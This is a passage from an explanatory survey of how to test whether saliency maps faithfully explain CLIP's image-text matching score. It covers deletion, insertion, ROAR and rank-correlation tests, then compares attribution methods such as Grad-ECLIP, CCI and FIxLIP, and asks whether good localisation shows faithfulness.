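| 3 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.125 | 0.255 |

P has an IMD of 0.063 and Q has 0.130. Q did worse on every localisation metric, but it is the more faithful map of this model. No other order can have a higher IMD, because Q ranks the patches exactly by their effect on the score.

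Like average precision, these tests use only the order of the values, so a nearly flat map that ranked the patches in the same order would score the same as Q.

An IMD also needs to be compared with the average IMD of a random order, which is 0.03 in this example. Zhao and colleagues remove 0.5% of the pixels at a time and stop after 100 steps, when half the image is gone. Up to that point, the deletion image always has at least as many visible pixels as the insertion image, so a random order will tend to have a negative IMD. If the test on the bird picture stopped after three patches, a random order would average −0.06, while P would get −0.05 and Q 0.08.

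The choice of output matters too. In their ImageNet test, Zhao and colleagues track CLIP's zero-shot accuracy instead of the matching score. The map explains the score for one text, and that score can change without affecting which category ranks first. Tracking accuracy also reintroduces human labels into the test, because they determine the correct category.

### Unfamiliar images and the choice of filling

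A model normally sees complete photographs, so an image with grey holes may lower its output just because it looks strange. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new models on images damaged in the same way, accuracy reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to recognise the object, so most of the original drop came from the model's unfamiliarity with such images.

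Masking parts of an image can add evidence as well as remove it. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval region on a plain background may look like a balloon to a classifier. They therefore start the insertion test from a blurred image, which has fewer sharp edges. For the deletion test, they replace pixels with a constant grey, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

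These choices affect which methods win. If a pixel with value $x_i$ has weight $w_i$ in a linear model, replacing it with a value $c$ lowers the output by

$$w_i(x_i-c)$$

Suppose one pixel has value 1.0 and weight 0.10, and another has value 0.6 and weight 0.20. Filling the first pixel with black ($c=0$) lowers the output by 0.10, and filling the second lowers it by 0.12. With mid-grey ($c=0.5$), the drops are 0.05 and 0.02, so the order is reversed. Neither order is wrong, because a pixel's importance is undefined until the replacement value is specified.

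Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested 11 kinds of filling on real classifiers, including black, average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. With a ResNet-50, the ranking of map methods by deletion changed greatly with the filling, while the ranking by insertion was much more stable. But 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data, as measured by the distance between their features in the model and those of the nearest training image. Most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images. Insertion may therefore mainly measure how quickly a map makes the image look normal again.

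For a vision transformer, deletion was just as unstable and insertion became slightly unstable. Other researchers had proposed subtracting deletion from insertion as a more consistent measure, but Picard and colleagues tested it with 10 fillings and 12 map methods and found that its ranking also depended on the filling. They suggest that the earlier tests looked stable because they used only fillings that remove little information.

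Picard and colleagues also present a proof for linear models. With black filling, the best order for deleting pixels follows weight times pixel value, which favours methods such as RISE. When the filling adds random noise to the pixel instead, the best order depends only on the weights. Because the noise is never negative, adding it to a pixel with a positive weight raises the output, so the lowest deletion score comes from starting with the smallest weights. The paper therefore has the sign wrong when it concludes that this filling favours plain gradient maps. Its main claim, that the best order depends on the filling, still holds.

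There may be no perfect way to fill in the removed part of an image. Among the standard fillings, those that removed more information also made the images less normal. Software that paints in a realistic replacement can preserve the evidence being tested. For example, if a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, the software may replace the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead generate an image that produces almost no activity in the model's second-to-last layer, and use it as the filling. This gave a better compromise between removing information and keeping the images normal, but each model needs its own filling image.

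*RISE* and these later studies show that a ranking based on a single filling is weak evidence. They used ordinary image classifiers, so they do not show how much a ranking of CLIP maps would change with a different filling.

Deletion and insertion can also favour different kinds of map. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps do well on deletion because they remove a few important areas at once, while more spread-out maps do well on insertion because they add useful secondary information. The paper prefers deletion, which starts from the original image, to insertion, which starts from a black image in the paper's experiments.

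### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues dealt with the problem of unfamiliar images by retraining. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour in both the training and test images, then trains a new model from scratch on the altered training images. If the new model is much less accurate, the removed pixels contained information that was hard to replace.

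They tested retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if this worst possible ranking were a good one. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until all 12 uninformative features were gone. On photographs, maps from several basic gradient methods did no better than a random ranking.

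However, ROAR tests a retrained model instead of the original. Suppose bird photographs contain two good clues, the bird and the water, and the original model uses only the water. A map that highlights the bird could still get a good ROAR score if the bird is the better clue for the retrained model.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that a map can get a better ROAR score while losing all its information about the model. In their example, an image has two pixels, and the correct label depends only on the left one. Some models rely on the left pixel and others on the right, and each map marks the pixel that its model uses. Changing every map to mark the left pixel improves the ROAR score, because ROAR then always removes the pixel that determines the label. But the maps are now the same for every model, so they no longer show which pixel a model uses.

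A similar effect appeared with real images. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons using ROAD, a variant designed to reduce other problems with removal tests.

This is probably because blurred maps remove compact areas, which are harder to reconstruct than scattered pixels. One test removed half of each bird photograph at random, without using any information about the model. A retrained model still had 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered, but 28% when they formed a rectangle.

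A full ROAR test of CLIP would also require a lot of computation, because it would mean repeating CLIP's training on hundreds of millions of captioned images for every map method and every removal level.

### Necessary and sufficient evidence

A patch is necessary for a high score if hiding it makes the score fall while everything else stays visible. It is sufficient if showing it alone makes the score high. In the formula for the bird picture, W1 adds 0.08 whatever else is visible, so hiding it and showing it alone give the same measure of its importance. The two measures differ when the image contains redundant cues.

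Suppose instead that either water patch is enough for the full effect and that the bird has none:

$$S=0.10+0.14\max(W_1,W_2)$$

Hiding either W1 or W2 alone does not change the score, so a map made by hiding one patch at a time would be blank, even though the score depends entirely on the water. A map that ranks W1 first and W2 last would get the best possible insertion score (0.24) and the worst possible deletion score (0.217).

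In that case, a map that ranks both water patches first does well on both tests. Sometimes no single order is best for both. For example, the score might be 0.28 when either both bird patches or both water patches are visible, and 0.10 otherwise. The best order for insertion then starts with a complete pair, such as B1 and B2. For deletion, the best order starts with one patch from each pair, such as B1 and W1, because removing them breaks both pairs. IMD is 0.09 for both the order B1, B2, W1, W2 and the order B1, W1, B2, W2.

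Tests on text make the same distinction. Jacovi and Goldberg describe *comprehensiveness*, which measures how much the output changes when the highest-ranked parts are removed, and *sufficiency*, which measures the effect of keeping only those parts. Reporting deletion and insertion separately preserves this distinction, whereas IMD combines the two.

Retraining does not solve the problem of redundancy, because when a test removes only one of two equivalent cues, the retrained model can learn to use the other. Hooker and colleagues therefore measure accuracy at several levels of removal and look for a sudden drop when the last copy of the information disappears.

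Another approach is to let the explanation include pairs. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, give values to pairs of patches and words as well as to single ones. For the redundant water patches, this describes the score exactly:

$$S=0.10+0.14\,W_1+0.14\,W_2-0.14\,W_1W_2$$

The term is negative because the second water patch adds nothing once the first is visible. An ordinary heat map cannot represent that term.

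### Predicting the score for random masks

Deletion and insertion test a map along a single path, from its most important patch to its least important. Baniecki and colleagues also test explanations on many random combinations of visible patches and words. For a heat map, the predicted score for a combination $M$ is the sum of the values of its visible parts:

$$\hat S(M)=\sum_{i\in M}m_i$$

The test result is Spearman's rank correlation between these predictions and the model's actual scores. It is 1 if the map puts all the combinations in the same order as the model's scores. Because the correlation compares ranks, the map does not need to be on the same scale as the matching score.

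Each part stays visible with probability $p$. Baniecki and colleagues mainly used values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A higher $p$ keeps the inputs closer to normal images and captions. Setting $p$ makes explicit how much of the input is hidden, though unfamiliar inputs remain a problem. Results at several values show whether a map works only when most of the image is visible.

For the original formula of the bird picture, with all 64 combinations of patches counted equally, the correlation is 0.998 for Q and 0.62 for P. P's correlation is surprisingly high for a map that ranks the patches so badly, because both its predictions and the true scores tend to rise as more patches become visible. Even a map with the same positive value everywhere would have a positive correlation, since its prediction is proportional to the number of visible patches. The correlation of such a map is therefore a better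 baseline than zero.

In Baniecki and colleagues' tests on CLIP, existing map methods had correlations of about 0.5. Their own method did better, but it is fitted to predict the scores of randomly masked inputs, which is close to what the test measures.

### Randomising the model

A map can look convincing but hardly depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this by replacing a classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and comparing the maps before and after. A map that explains what the model has learned should change substantially.

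Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop, which discards negative signals on their way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. In a related check on models trained with randomly shuffled labels, Guided Backprop's maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

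The maps need to be compared numerically because visual comparison can easily mislead. With two methods that multiply gradients by pixel values, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, because the outline came from the photograph itself. But the positive and negative values had changed so much that the correlation with the original map was close to zero.

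However, whether a saliency method fails a sanity check can depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. On these tasks, both Guided Backprop and plain gradients passed, so the check gave no reason to prefer either.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues include weight randomisation alongside localisation, deletion and insertion, because a map could do well on the other tests and still depend little on the model. They found that maps based only on a network's activations barely changed when they randomised the classifier's final layer, so such maps can't explain why the model chose one category over another.

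This check is easy for explanations of CLIP to pass. The plain similarity map depends on learned weights throughout the image encoder, so randomising them would almost certainly change the map. It would therefore pass, even though it uses patch tokens that the matching score ignores.

### What a good score supports

The tests answer different questions, so a good result on one can't stand in for another.

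| Test | What a good score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removing the highest-ranked areas lowers the output quickly with this filling | Whether the loss of evidence or the strange image caused the drop |
| Insertion | The highest-ranked areas raise the output quickly from this starting image | Whether the model needs them when the rest of the photograph is visible |
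| IMD | The order does well on deletion and insertion combined | Whether it does well on both |
| ROAR | The highest-ranked areas contain information that a new model can't easily replace | Whether the original model used that information |
| Rank correlation | The map's values predict which masked inputs score higher, at this value of $p$ | Whether this holds for other amounts of masking, and whether an even map would do as well |
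| Weight randomisation | The map depends on what the model has learned | Whether it depends on the parts of the model that determine the score |

The most direct evidence that a map of CLIP's matching score is faithful comes from deletion, insertion and rank correlation tests measured on that score. This evidence is stronger if the map beats random and uniform maps under several ways of filling the removed regions. Even then, the result applies only to the tested model, texts and kinds of image.

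## Methods that trace the matching score back to the image

Some methods trace the matching score back to image patches by splitting it into contributions from inside the model. Others hide or disturb parts of the input and measure how the score changes. The two approaches can disagree about a patch, because its contribution to the score can differ from how much the score would drop without it.

### Adding up the contributions

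CLIP's class token is a running sum, so the image vector is also a sum, with terms for the token's starting value, the attention layers and the feed-forward networks. Gandelsman and colleagues split the attention part further, by layer $l$, head $h$ and token $i$:

$$\sum_{l,h,i}c_{i,l,h},\qquad c_{i,l,h}=P\,a_i^{l,h}\,W^{l,h}z_i^{l-1}$$

Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is token $i$ as it enters layer $l$, and $a_i^{l,h}$ is the class token's attention to it. The matrix $W^{l,h}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $P$ is CLIP's final projection. Summing over layers and heads gives the total contribution of each patch, and its dot product with the text vector gives the patch's value on the map:

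$$m_i=F_T\cdot\sum_{l,h}c_{i,l,h}$$

CLIP also normalises the class token before projecting it. This step is linear once the mean and spread are fixed at their values for the image, so the contributions still add up.

Summing over patches instead gives the contribution of each head. Gandelsman and colleagues searched a pool of 3,498 sentences for those that best described each head's output in the last four layers of a ViT-L/14. Some heads specialised in colour, shape, counting or location.

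The Waterbirds dataset places water birds and land birds on water and land backgrounds. Removing the direct contributions of the location heads raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten random heads raised it to only 57.7% in the best of five attempts. The location heads had therefore carried background information that affected the classifications.

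The researchers tested how well the maps localise objects in ImageNet photographs with object outlines, after subtracting the average map over all ImageNet category names. The maps reached a mean IoU of 54.5%, against 47.5% for the best earlier method in the comparison. With the average subtracted, a map explains why the image matches one name better than an average name, which is a narrower question than why it has a particular matching score.

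Even when patch contributions sum exactly to the score, they don't predict how the score changes when a patch is removed. Suppose a single head attends equally to a bird patch and a water patch, whose values alone would give scores of 0.30 and 0.20. Leaving normalisation aside, they contribute 0.15 and 0.10 to a total of 0.25. If the water patch is removed, all the attention goes to the bird patch and the score rises to 0.30, even though the water patch had contributed 0.10.

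The decomposition also leaves out indirect effects. If an early layer copies information about the water into the bird's token, the map shows that information's contribution at the bird's position. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studies the indirect effects of single neurons.

### Grad-ECLIP: gradients and loosened attention

Zhao and colleagues derive Grad-ECLIP from a similar sum. They write the image vector approximately as

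$$F_I\approx\sum_t \mathrm{LP}\big(o_{\text{cls}}^{(t)}\big)$$

where $o_{\text{cls}}^{(t)}$ is the attention output that layer $t$ adds to the class token, and LP stands for the operations that turn the class token into the image vector. (The sum also includes the class token's starting value, which is the same for every image.) The method then keeps only the last layer and approximates the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in its attention output. The weights are the gradients of the score:

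$$S\approx\sum_c w_c\,o_{\text{cls},c}=\sum_i a_i\sum_c w_c v_{i,c},\qquad w_c=\frac{\partial S}{\partial o_{\text{cls},c}}$$

The right-hand sum has one term for each patch, made up of the patch's value vector $v_i$, the gradient weights $w_c$ and the attention weight $a_i$. The final map replaces $a_i$ with a looser weight $\lambda_i$ and sets negative results to zero:

$$m_i=\max\Big(0,\ \lambda_i\sum_c w_c v_{i,c}\Big)$$

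The derivation involves six approximations or omissions:

1. It treats LP as linear, although LP includes normalisation, and it has no separate terms for the feed-forward networks.
2. It matches the slope of the score, not its value, so the patch values need not add up to the score. For example, lengthening the image vector doesn't change its cosine with the text, so the slope in that direction is zero.
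3. It ignores all layers except the last.
4. It computes attention with one head instead of CLIP's 12.
5. It replaces the softmax weights with the query-key products, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
6. It discards negative values, so the map can't show which patches lowered the score.

The fifth change can reverse the order of two patches. In this invented example, the third column shows the sum of $w_c v_{i,c}$ for each patch:

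| Patch | Scaled query-key product | Weighted value | Softmax weight | Result with softmax | Loosened weight | Result with loosened weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 8 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Bird | 6 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Sky | 2 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0 |

With the softmax weights, the water contributes four times as much as the bird. After loosening, the bird is the brightest patch.

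Zhao and colleagues loosened the attention because the softmax weights were so concentrated on a few patches that the map looked like a plain attention map. Loosening also improved the results. On ImageNet, IMD (the insertion result minus the deletion result) was 0.137 with the loosened weights and 0.118 with no position weights.

Using more layers, as the original sum would suggest, made the maps less faithful by the same measure. In a test of how well CLIP finds COCO images from their captions, IMD fell from 0.033 with the last layer alone to −0.044 with four layers and −0.147 with all 12. According to the paper, this is because early layers contain less meaning and add noise.

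High-norm tokens may also help explain why a more literal version of the formula does worse. Deleting the pixels under these tokens may have little effect, even when the class token relies heavily on the tokens themselves.

Using a single head also affects what the maps show. In Zhao and colleagues' examples, maps made with CLIP's original heads highlighted some of the surroundings, and different heads highlighted different regions. The single-head map focused more on the named object. If CLIP uses the surroundings, the single-head map leaves out part of the explanation.

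Grad-ECLIP can also rate the words in a caption, using the end-of-text token in place of the class token. Combining the last eight layers worked best for text.

### M2IB: keeping the score high under noise

Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, add noise inside the encoder and look for the features that the match with the text needs most. Their method, M2IB, takes the output $f$ of one layer and replaces it with

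$$z=\lambda\odot f+\sigma(1-\lambda)\odot\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, $\sigma$ sets its strength, and $\odot$ means multiplying number by number. A feature passes through unchanged when its $\lambda$ is 1 and becomes pure noise when its $\lambda$ is 0. For each image and text, M2IB searches for the $\lambda$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(g(z),F_T)\big]-\beta\,D(z)$$

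Here $g$ is the rest of the encoder, and $D$ is a penalty that grows as $z$ keeps more information about the image. The first term keeps the match with the text high, while the penalty favours replacing as many features as possible with noise. The remaining features form the map.

M2IB's objective rewards a high score rather than one close to CLIP's original score. M2IB can therefore suppress a patch that was lowering the score, and that patch will look the same on the map as an irrelevant one. The result also depends on the choice of layer, $\sigma$ and $\beta$. Zhao and colleagues argue that these settings limit the method's practical use.

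### CCI: blocking one region at a time

Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), which Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi introduced in *Concept Regions Matter*, measures what the score loses without a region. It works in four steps:

1. Group the image's patch tokens into clusters of similar tokens. The water might form one cluster and the bird another.
2. For one cluster, set the query-key products that lead to its patches to minus infinity, in every head of every layer. After the softmax, no token gives those patches any attention.
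3. Compute the matching score again and subtract it from the original score. Repeat this for every cluster.
4. Divide each drop by the sum of all the drops, and give the result to every patch in the cluster.

With $s_k$ for the score when cluster $k$ is blocked, the value of each patch in that cluster is

$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j(s-s_j)}$$

Blocking every layer also cuts off the indirect routes that Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition leaves out. If only the last layer were blocked, information about the water could still reach the class token through the bird's token. CCI needs no colour to fill the gap, although CLIP was not trained on images with missing patches either.

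Clustering helps with redundant evidence. If either of two water patches is enough on its own, for example, CCI usually puts them in the same cluster and hides both. It would still miss redundancy between clusters, such as when either the bird or the water is enough. The final division reverses the map if blocking some clusters raises the score so much that the drops add up to a negative number.

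The clusters come from the final patch tokens, which CLIP's score does not use. The score determines how bright each region is but not its outline, so a region can have a sharp outline even if only part of it affected the score.

Agarwal and colleagues used deletion and insertion to compare CCI with earlier methods. The table shows results for CLIP's ViT-B/16, with maps made for the correct category name or caption. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

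| Test | Grad-ECLIP | CCI |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, correct category ranked first: deletion | 0.246 | 0.181 |
| ImageNet, correct category ranked first: insertion | 0.384 | 0.418 |
| COCO, correct image in the top five: deletion | 0.267 | 0.106 |
| COCO, correct image in the top five: insertion | 0.320 | 0.351 |

CCI did better on all four, with the biggest difference in COCO deletion. The Grad-ECLIP figures match those in Zhao and colleagues' paper, so they were probably copied from it. Agarwal and colleagues filled deleted pixels with random noise, and the comparison is fair only if Zhao and colleagues did the same, because the filling can change the ranking of methods. CCI may also benefit from deleting whole regions, which leaves fewer surrounding clues than deleting scattered pixels.

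A high CCI value means that a region matters for one text's score, but not necessarily that it favours that text over others. Suppose that hiding the bird lowers the score for "bird" by 0.010, the average score for other categories by 0.002, and the score for "aeroplane" by 0.012. The region matters more for "bird" than for the average category, but hiding it puts "bird" further ahead of "aeroplane".

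In *Beyond Mean Foils*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that the region that most lowers an object's score often lowers another category's score even more. They took the region with the largest drop for each of almost 30,000 images, and kept those that lay at least half inside the object's box and lowered its score more than they lowered the average score of the other categories. With ViT-B/16, 64.4% of the kept regions on COCO and 42.3% on VOC 2007 lowered some other category's score more than the object's. Part of the difference may be because COCO has 79 other categories to compare with and VOC has only 19.

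Other objects in the images explain few of these failures. Leaving out all other categories marked in the image reduced the failure rates by only 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points. Many of the failures were also very small. When Liu and colleagues counted only differences in the matching score larger than about 0.005, the share fell to 13.7% on VOC but was still 36.1% on COCO.

Choosing a different cluster would rarely have helped, because in more than 92% of the COCO failures, none of the eight clusters lowered the right category's score more than every other category's. CCI may therefore need different regions, or a measure based on the difference between two scores, to explain why CLIP chose one category over another.

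### FIxLIP: masking patches and words together

All the image maps described so far give each patch one value for the whole text. For "a bird and a boat", a map that highlights both objects can't show which word goes with which region.

Two imaginary models process an image with one bird patch and one boat patch. Model A connects each patch with the correct word, while Model B connects the bird patch with "boat" and the boat patch with "bird".

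| Visible patches | Visible words | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | "bird" | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Bird | "boat" | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Boat | "bird" | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Boat | "boat" | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Bird | Both | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Boat | Both | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Both | "bird" | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Both | "boat" | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Both | Both | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Hiding either patch while keeping the full caption lowers the score by 0.10 in both models, and so does hiding either word while keeping the full image. The two models therefore have identical image maps and identical word maps, and can be told apart only by hiding patches and words together.

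A user could make separate maps for "a bird" and "a boat", but these would explain the scores for those phrases rather than the score for the full caption, and CLIP's vector for a caption is not simply the sum of the vectors for its words.

FIxLIP, by Baniecki and colleagues, hides random combinations of patches and words and fits a formula to the resulting scores. For a combination $M$ of visible parts, it predicts

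$$\hat S(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

Each $e_i$ is the value of a single patch or word, and each $e_{ij}$ is the extra effect of two parts being visible together. A pair can be two patches, two words, or a patch and a word. FIxLIP chooses the values by least squares, which minimises the average squared difference between the predicted and actual scores. In the example above, Model A has pair values of 0.10 for the bird patch with "bird" and for the boat patch with "boat". Model B has the same values for the bird patch with "boat" and for the boat patch with "bird".

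As in the random-mask test, each part stays visible with a chosen probability $p$. A high $p$ makes the explanation more accurate when most of the input is visible, and a low $p$ makes it more accurate when little is left. The choice also matters when FIxLIP's result is reduced to an ordinary heat map, where each patch gets

$$m_i=e_i+p\sum_{j\ne i}e_{ij}$$

The two redundant water patches from the earlier example are worth 0.14 each, with a pair value of −0.14. Each gets 0.098 on the heat map when $p$ is 0.3 and 0.042 when $p$ is 0.7. Both maps describe the same model but average over different amounts of masking.

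Fitting all the pairs requires many scores. An image with 196 patches and a caption with 30 text tokens together have 25,425 pairs. Because CLIP has separate encoders for images and text, FIxLIP saves time by encoding a set of masked images and a set of masked texts, then comparing every image with every text. About 1,450 of each would give the two million scores that the main experiments used. For larger inputs, the researchers reduced the number of pairs, for example by including only the 72 patches and words with the largest individual values.

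To test whether methods could match words with regions, they combined four ImageNet photographs into one image and named up to four of the objects. Random values would score 0.25. Grad-ECLIP's score fell from 0.68 with one named object to 0.28 with four, while FIxLIP's stayed above 0.8 with $p=0.7$. This is partly due to the test's design, since Grad-ECLIP's image map cannot assign different regions to different words. The test also assumes that the model should connect each word with its own object, so it measures localisation more than faithfulness.

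FIxLIP can only approximate three-way interactions with pairwise ones. In a picture with several balls, for example, the matching score for "a red ball" may depend on the combination of an image patch, the word "red" and the word "ball".

### Searching for the best regions

Search-based methods build a ranking by trying out regions on the model. They divide the image into $n$ regions and look for a set $S$ that gives a high value of

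$$F(S)=\alpha f(x_S)+(1-\alpha)\big(1-f(x_{U\setminus S})\big)$$

Here $x_S$ is the image with only the regions in $S$ visible, $x_{U\setminus S}$ is the image with those regions hidden, and $f$ is the model's response, such as the probability of a category. The first term rewards regions that are sufficient for a high response, and the second rewards regions that are necessary for it. When $f$ is a category probability from CLIP, it depends on the scores of all the categories, so the ranking explains a classification rather than a single matching score.

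Greedy search starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the region that raises $F$ most. With 64 regions, this takes $64+63+\dots+1=2{,}080$ trials, and each trial runs the model once on the visible regions and once on the hidden ones. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 4,080 runs per image in practice.

Researchers have often justified greedy search with a mathematical guarantee for problems with diminishing returns, in which a region adds less the more regions are already visible. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, prove that this guarantee doesn't apply here except in a trivial case. The reason is easy to see when $\alpha$ is one half, because then

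$$F(S)+F(U\setminus S)=1$$

It follows that a region adds the same amount to $F$ whether it is added first or last. Diminishing returns would mean that this amount never grows as other regions are added, so $F$ can have diminishing returns only if each region's contribution is fixed, regardless of which others are present. Greedy search may still work well, but for reasons other than diminishing returns.

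PhaseWin is a faster version of greedy search. It tests all the remaining regions once, accepts the best one, and sets aside those with much smaller effects. It then compares only a small group of promising regions before the next full test. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of regions, not to its square. In tests by Gu, Wang and colleagues, it needed about 1,500 to 1,900 runs per image with two ResNets, but its rankings were worse than those of full greedy search.

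Greedy search can also miss two regions that raise the response only when both are visible, because neither looks useful on its own. TRACE, the main method in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need*, therefore searches for a whole set of $k$ regions. It samples many random sets, keeps the best ones, and makes their regions more likely to be sampled in the next round. The final set can serve as the explanation, or greedy search can start from it to rank all the regions.

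### Optimising the test

The next table compares what the methods measure, how long they take to run and how closely they resemble the tests of faithfulness. Zhao and colleagues measured the times on the same graphics card.

| Method | What the map shows | Cost per image | Similarity to the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition | Direct contributions to the image vector | One run of the model | Low; nothing is hidden |
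| Grad-ECLIP | Approximate effect of the last layer's value vectors on the score | 0.017 seconds | Low, but IMD guided the choice of layers |
| M2IB | Features that keep the score high under noise | 0.58 seconds | Moderate; resembles insertion, with noise inside the model |
| CCI | Drop in the score when a cluster is blocked | One run, plus one for each cluster | High; resembles deletion, but blocks attention |
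| FIxLIP | Effects of patches, words and pairs on masked scores | About two million scores | Nearly the same as predicting scores for random masks |
| Greedy search | Regions that raise the response when shown or lower it when hidden | About 4,080 runs for 64 regions | Nearly the same as insertion and deletion |

If faithfulness means predicting what happens when parts of an image are hidden, it is reasonable for a method to hide parts of the image and optimise for the same measure as the test. But a good result on that test then mainly shows that the optimisation worked. It can't show that the test was sound, and a search through thousands of masked images may find some that get a high response only because they look strange.

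TRACE's results show how closely a ranking can follow its objective. By default, TRACE rewards only sufficiency, which insertion measures. With CLIP's ResNet-101 and correctly classified images, starting greedy search from TRACE's set raised the insertion score from 0.668 to 0.685 but worsened the deletion score from 0.046 to 0.072. With an ordinary ResNet-101 classifier, insertion also improved, from 0.841 to 0.848, while deletion worsened from 0.130 to 0.142.

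A fairer comparison would test each method's ranking with a kind of masking that the method did not use. CCI comes closer to this than greedy search does, because CCI blocks attention inside the model, whereas the deletion test replaces pixels. For greedy search, the test could fill the hidden regions differently, and for FIxLIP it could use a different value of $p$.

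## Does good localisation show that an explanation is faithful?

A map that lands on the named object looks like a good explanation. Anyone who accepts it for that reason is relying on an argument like this:

1. The map covers the object that the text names.
2. The model's matching score depends on that object.
3. The map covers the object because the score depends on it.
4. Therefore the map is faithful.

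Localisation metrics measure only whether the map covers the object. The next two statements are about the model, so they need separate evidence.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't prove the conclusion. They show that the map is right about the object, but not that it includes everything that matters, such as the sand in the beach photograph.

### When the score depends on the surroundings

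CLIP sometimes gives the right answer because of what surrounds the object. In one photograph shown by Agarwal and colleagues, CLIP correctly names a water ouzel, a small bird that feeds in streams. Their method, CCI, blocks one region of the image at a time, and its map highlights the water instead of the bird. A map that covered only the bird would localise it perfectly but would be an unfaithful explanation of CLIP's answer.

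To see how often the background misleads CLIP, they made CCI maps for ViT-B/16's predictions on ImageNet and compared them with automatically drawn outlines of the foreground. They report 9.1% for errors driven by the background. This must be a share of the errors, not of all images, because they report 60.4% for confusions between similar-looking categories on CounterAnimals, a set of animal photographs, and CLIP misclassifies fewer than half of the images in either part of that set. CLIP is wrong on roughly 32% of ImageNet, so background errors make up about 3% of all ImageNet images.

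The count doesn't show that the score depends on the named object in the other 97%. It leaves out correct answers, including the water ouzel. It also treats every prominent object as foreground, so if a bucket next to the correct object misleads CLIP, the error counts as foreground-driven. Each error also gets only one label, even if both the object and the background contributed to it.

Baniecki and colleagues found a stranger case with FIxLIP, which hides image patches and caption words together. In one image, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" in the caption and a patch showing the word "dollar". They say one could call the model right for the wrong reasons. A map that highlighted only the doll would not have shown this interaction.

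These diagnoses also come from attribution methods, so anyone who uses the water ouzel or the doll to argue that other maps are unfaithful is assuming that CCI or FIxLIP is faithful. The argument has some force, because both methods measure real changes in the score when part of the input is missing. But CLIP wasn't trained on such inputs, so evidence that doesn't depend on a map is more convincing.

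Agarwal and colleagues also provide such evidence. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 categories and used an image-editing model to place each object in front of 20 backgrounds, such as a beach, a living room and a railway track. On these 33,000 images, which form part of their COVAR dataset, the accuracy of ViT-B/16 averaged 23.8 percentage points lower than on the originals. The drop was more than 50 points for the water ouzel, which agrees with the CCI map, but there was almost none for chimpanzees and warplanes.

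The editing model may have damaged some of the objects, and the experiment has no control in which that model redrew the original background. Damage alone probably doesn't explain the errors, though, because the wrong answers often matched the new scene. On railway tracks, CLIP's most frequent answers included "bullet train" and "freight car", neither of which is among the 33 categories. In one example, CLIP labelled an African elephant on a railway track as a freight car after the researchers made the elephant smaller in the frame.

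Object size generally affects accuracy. When Agarwal and colleagues made the objects smaller in the image by drawing more background around them, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%. The share of errors that CCI attributed to the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%.

However, accuracy isn't the same as the matching score. A railway track may raise the score for "freight car" without lowering the score for "African elephant". The classification would then depend on the track, but a map for "African elephant" that highlights only the elephant could still be faithful. COVAR shows that CLIP's choices between categories depend on the background, but not how much the background changes the score for any one text.

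Experiments on the image vector support the same conclusion. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits the vectors of ViT-B/32 into 50 components, or "concepts", and removes those associated with the background. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background by 22.6%. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, removing misleading concepts raised accuracy from 6.2% to 18.8%. If CLIP's decisions had not depended on the background information, removing it would not have changed them. Gandelsman and colleagues got a similar result on Waterbirds when they removed the contributions of attention heads that specialise in location.

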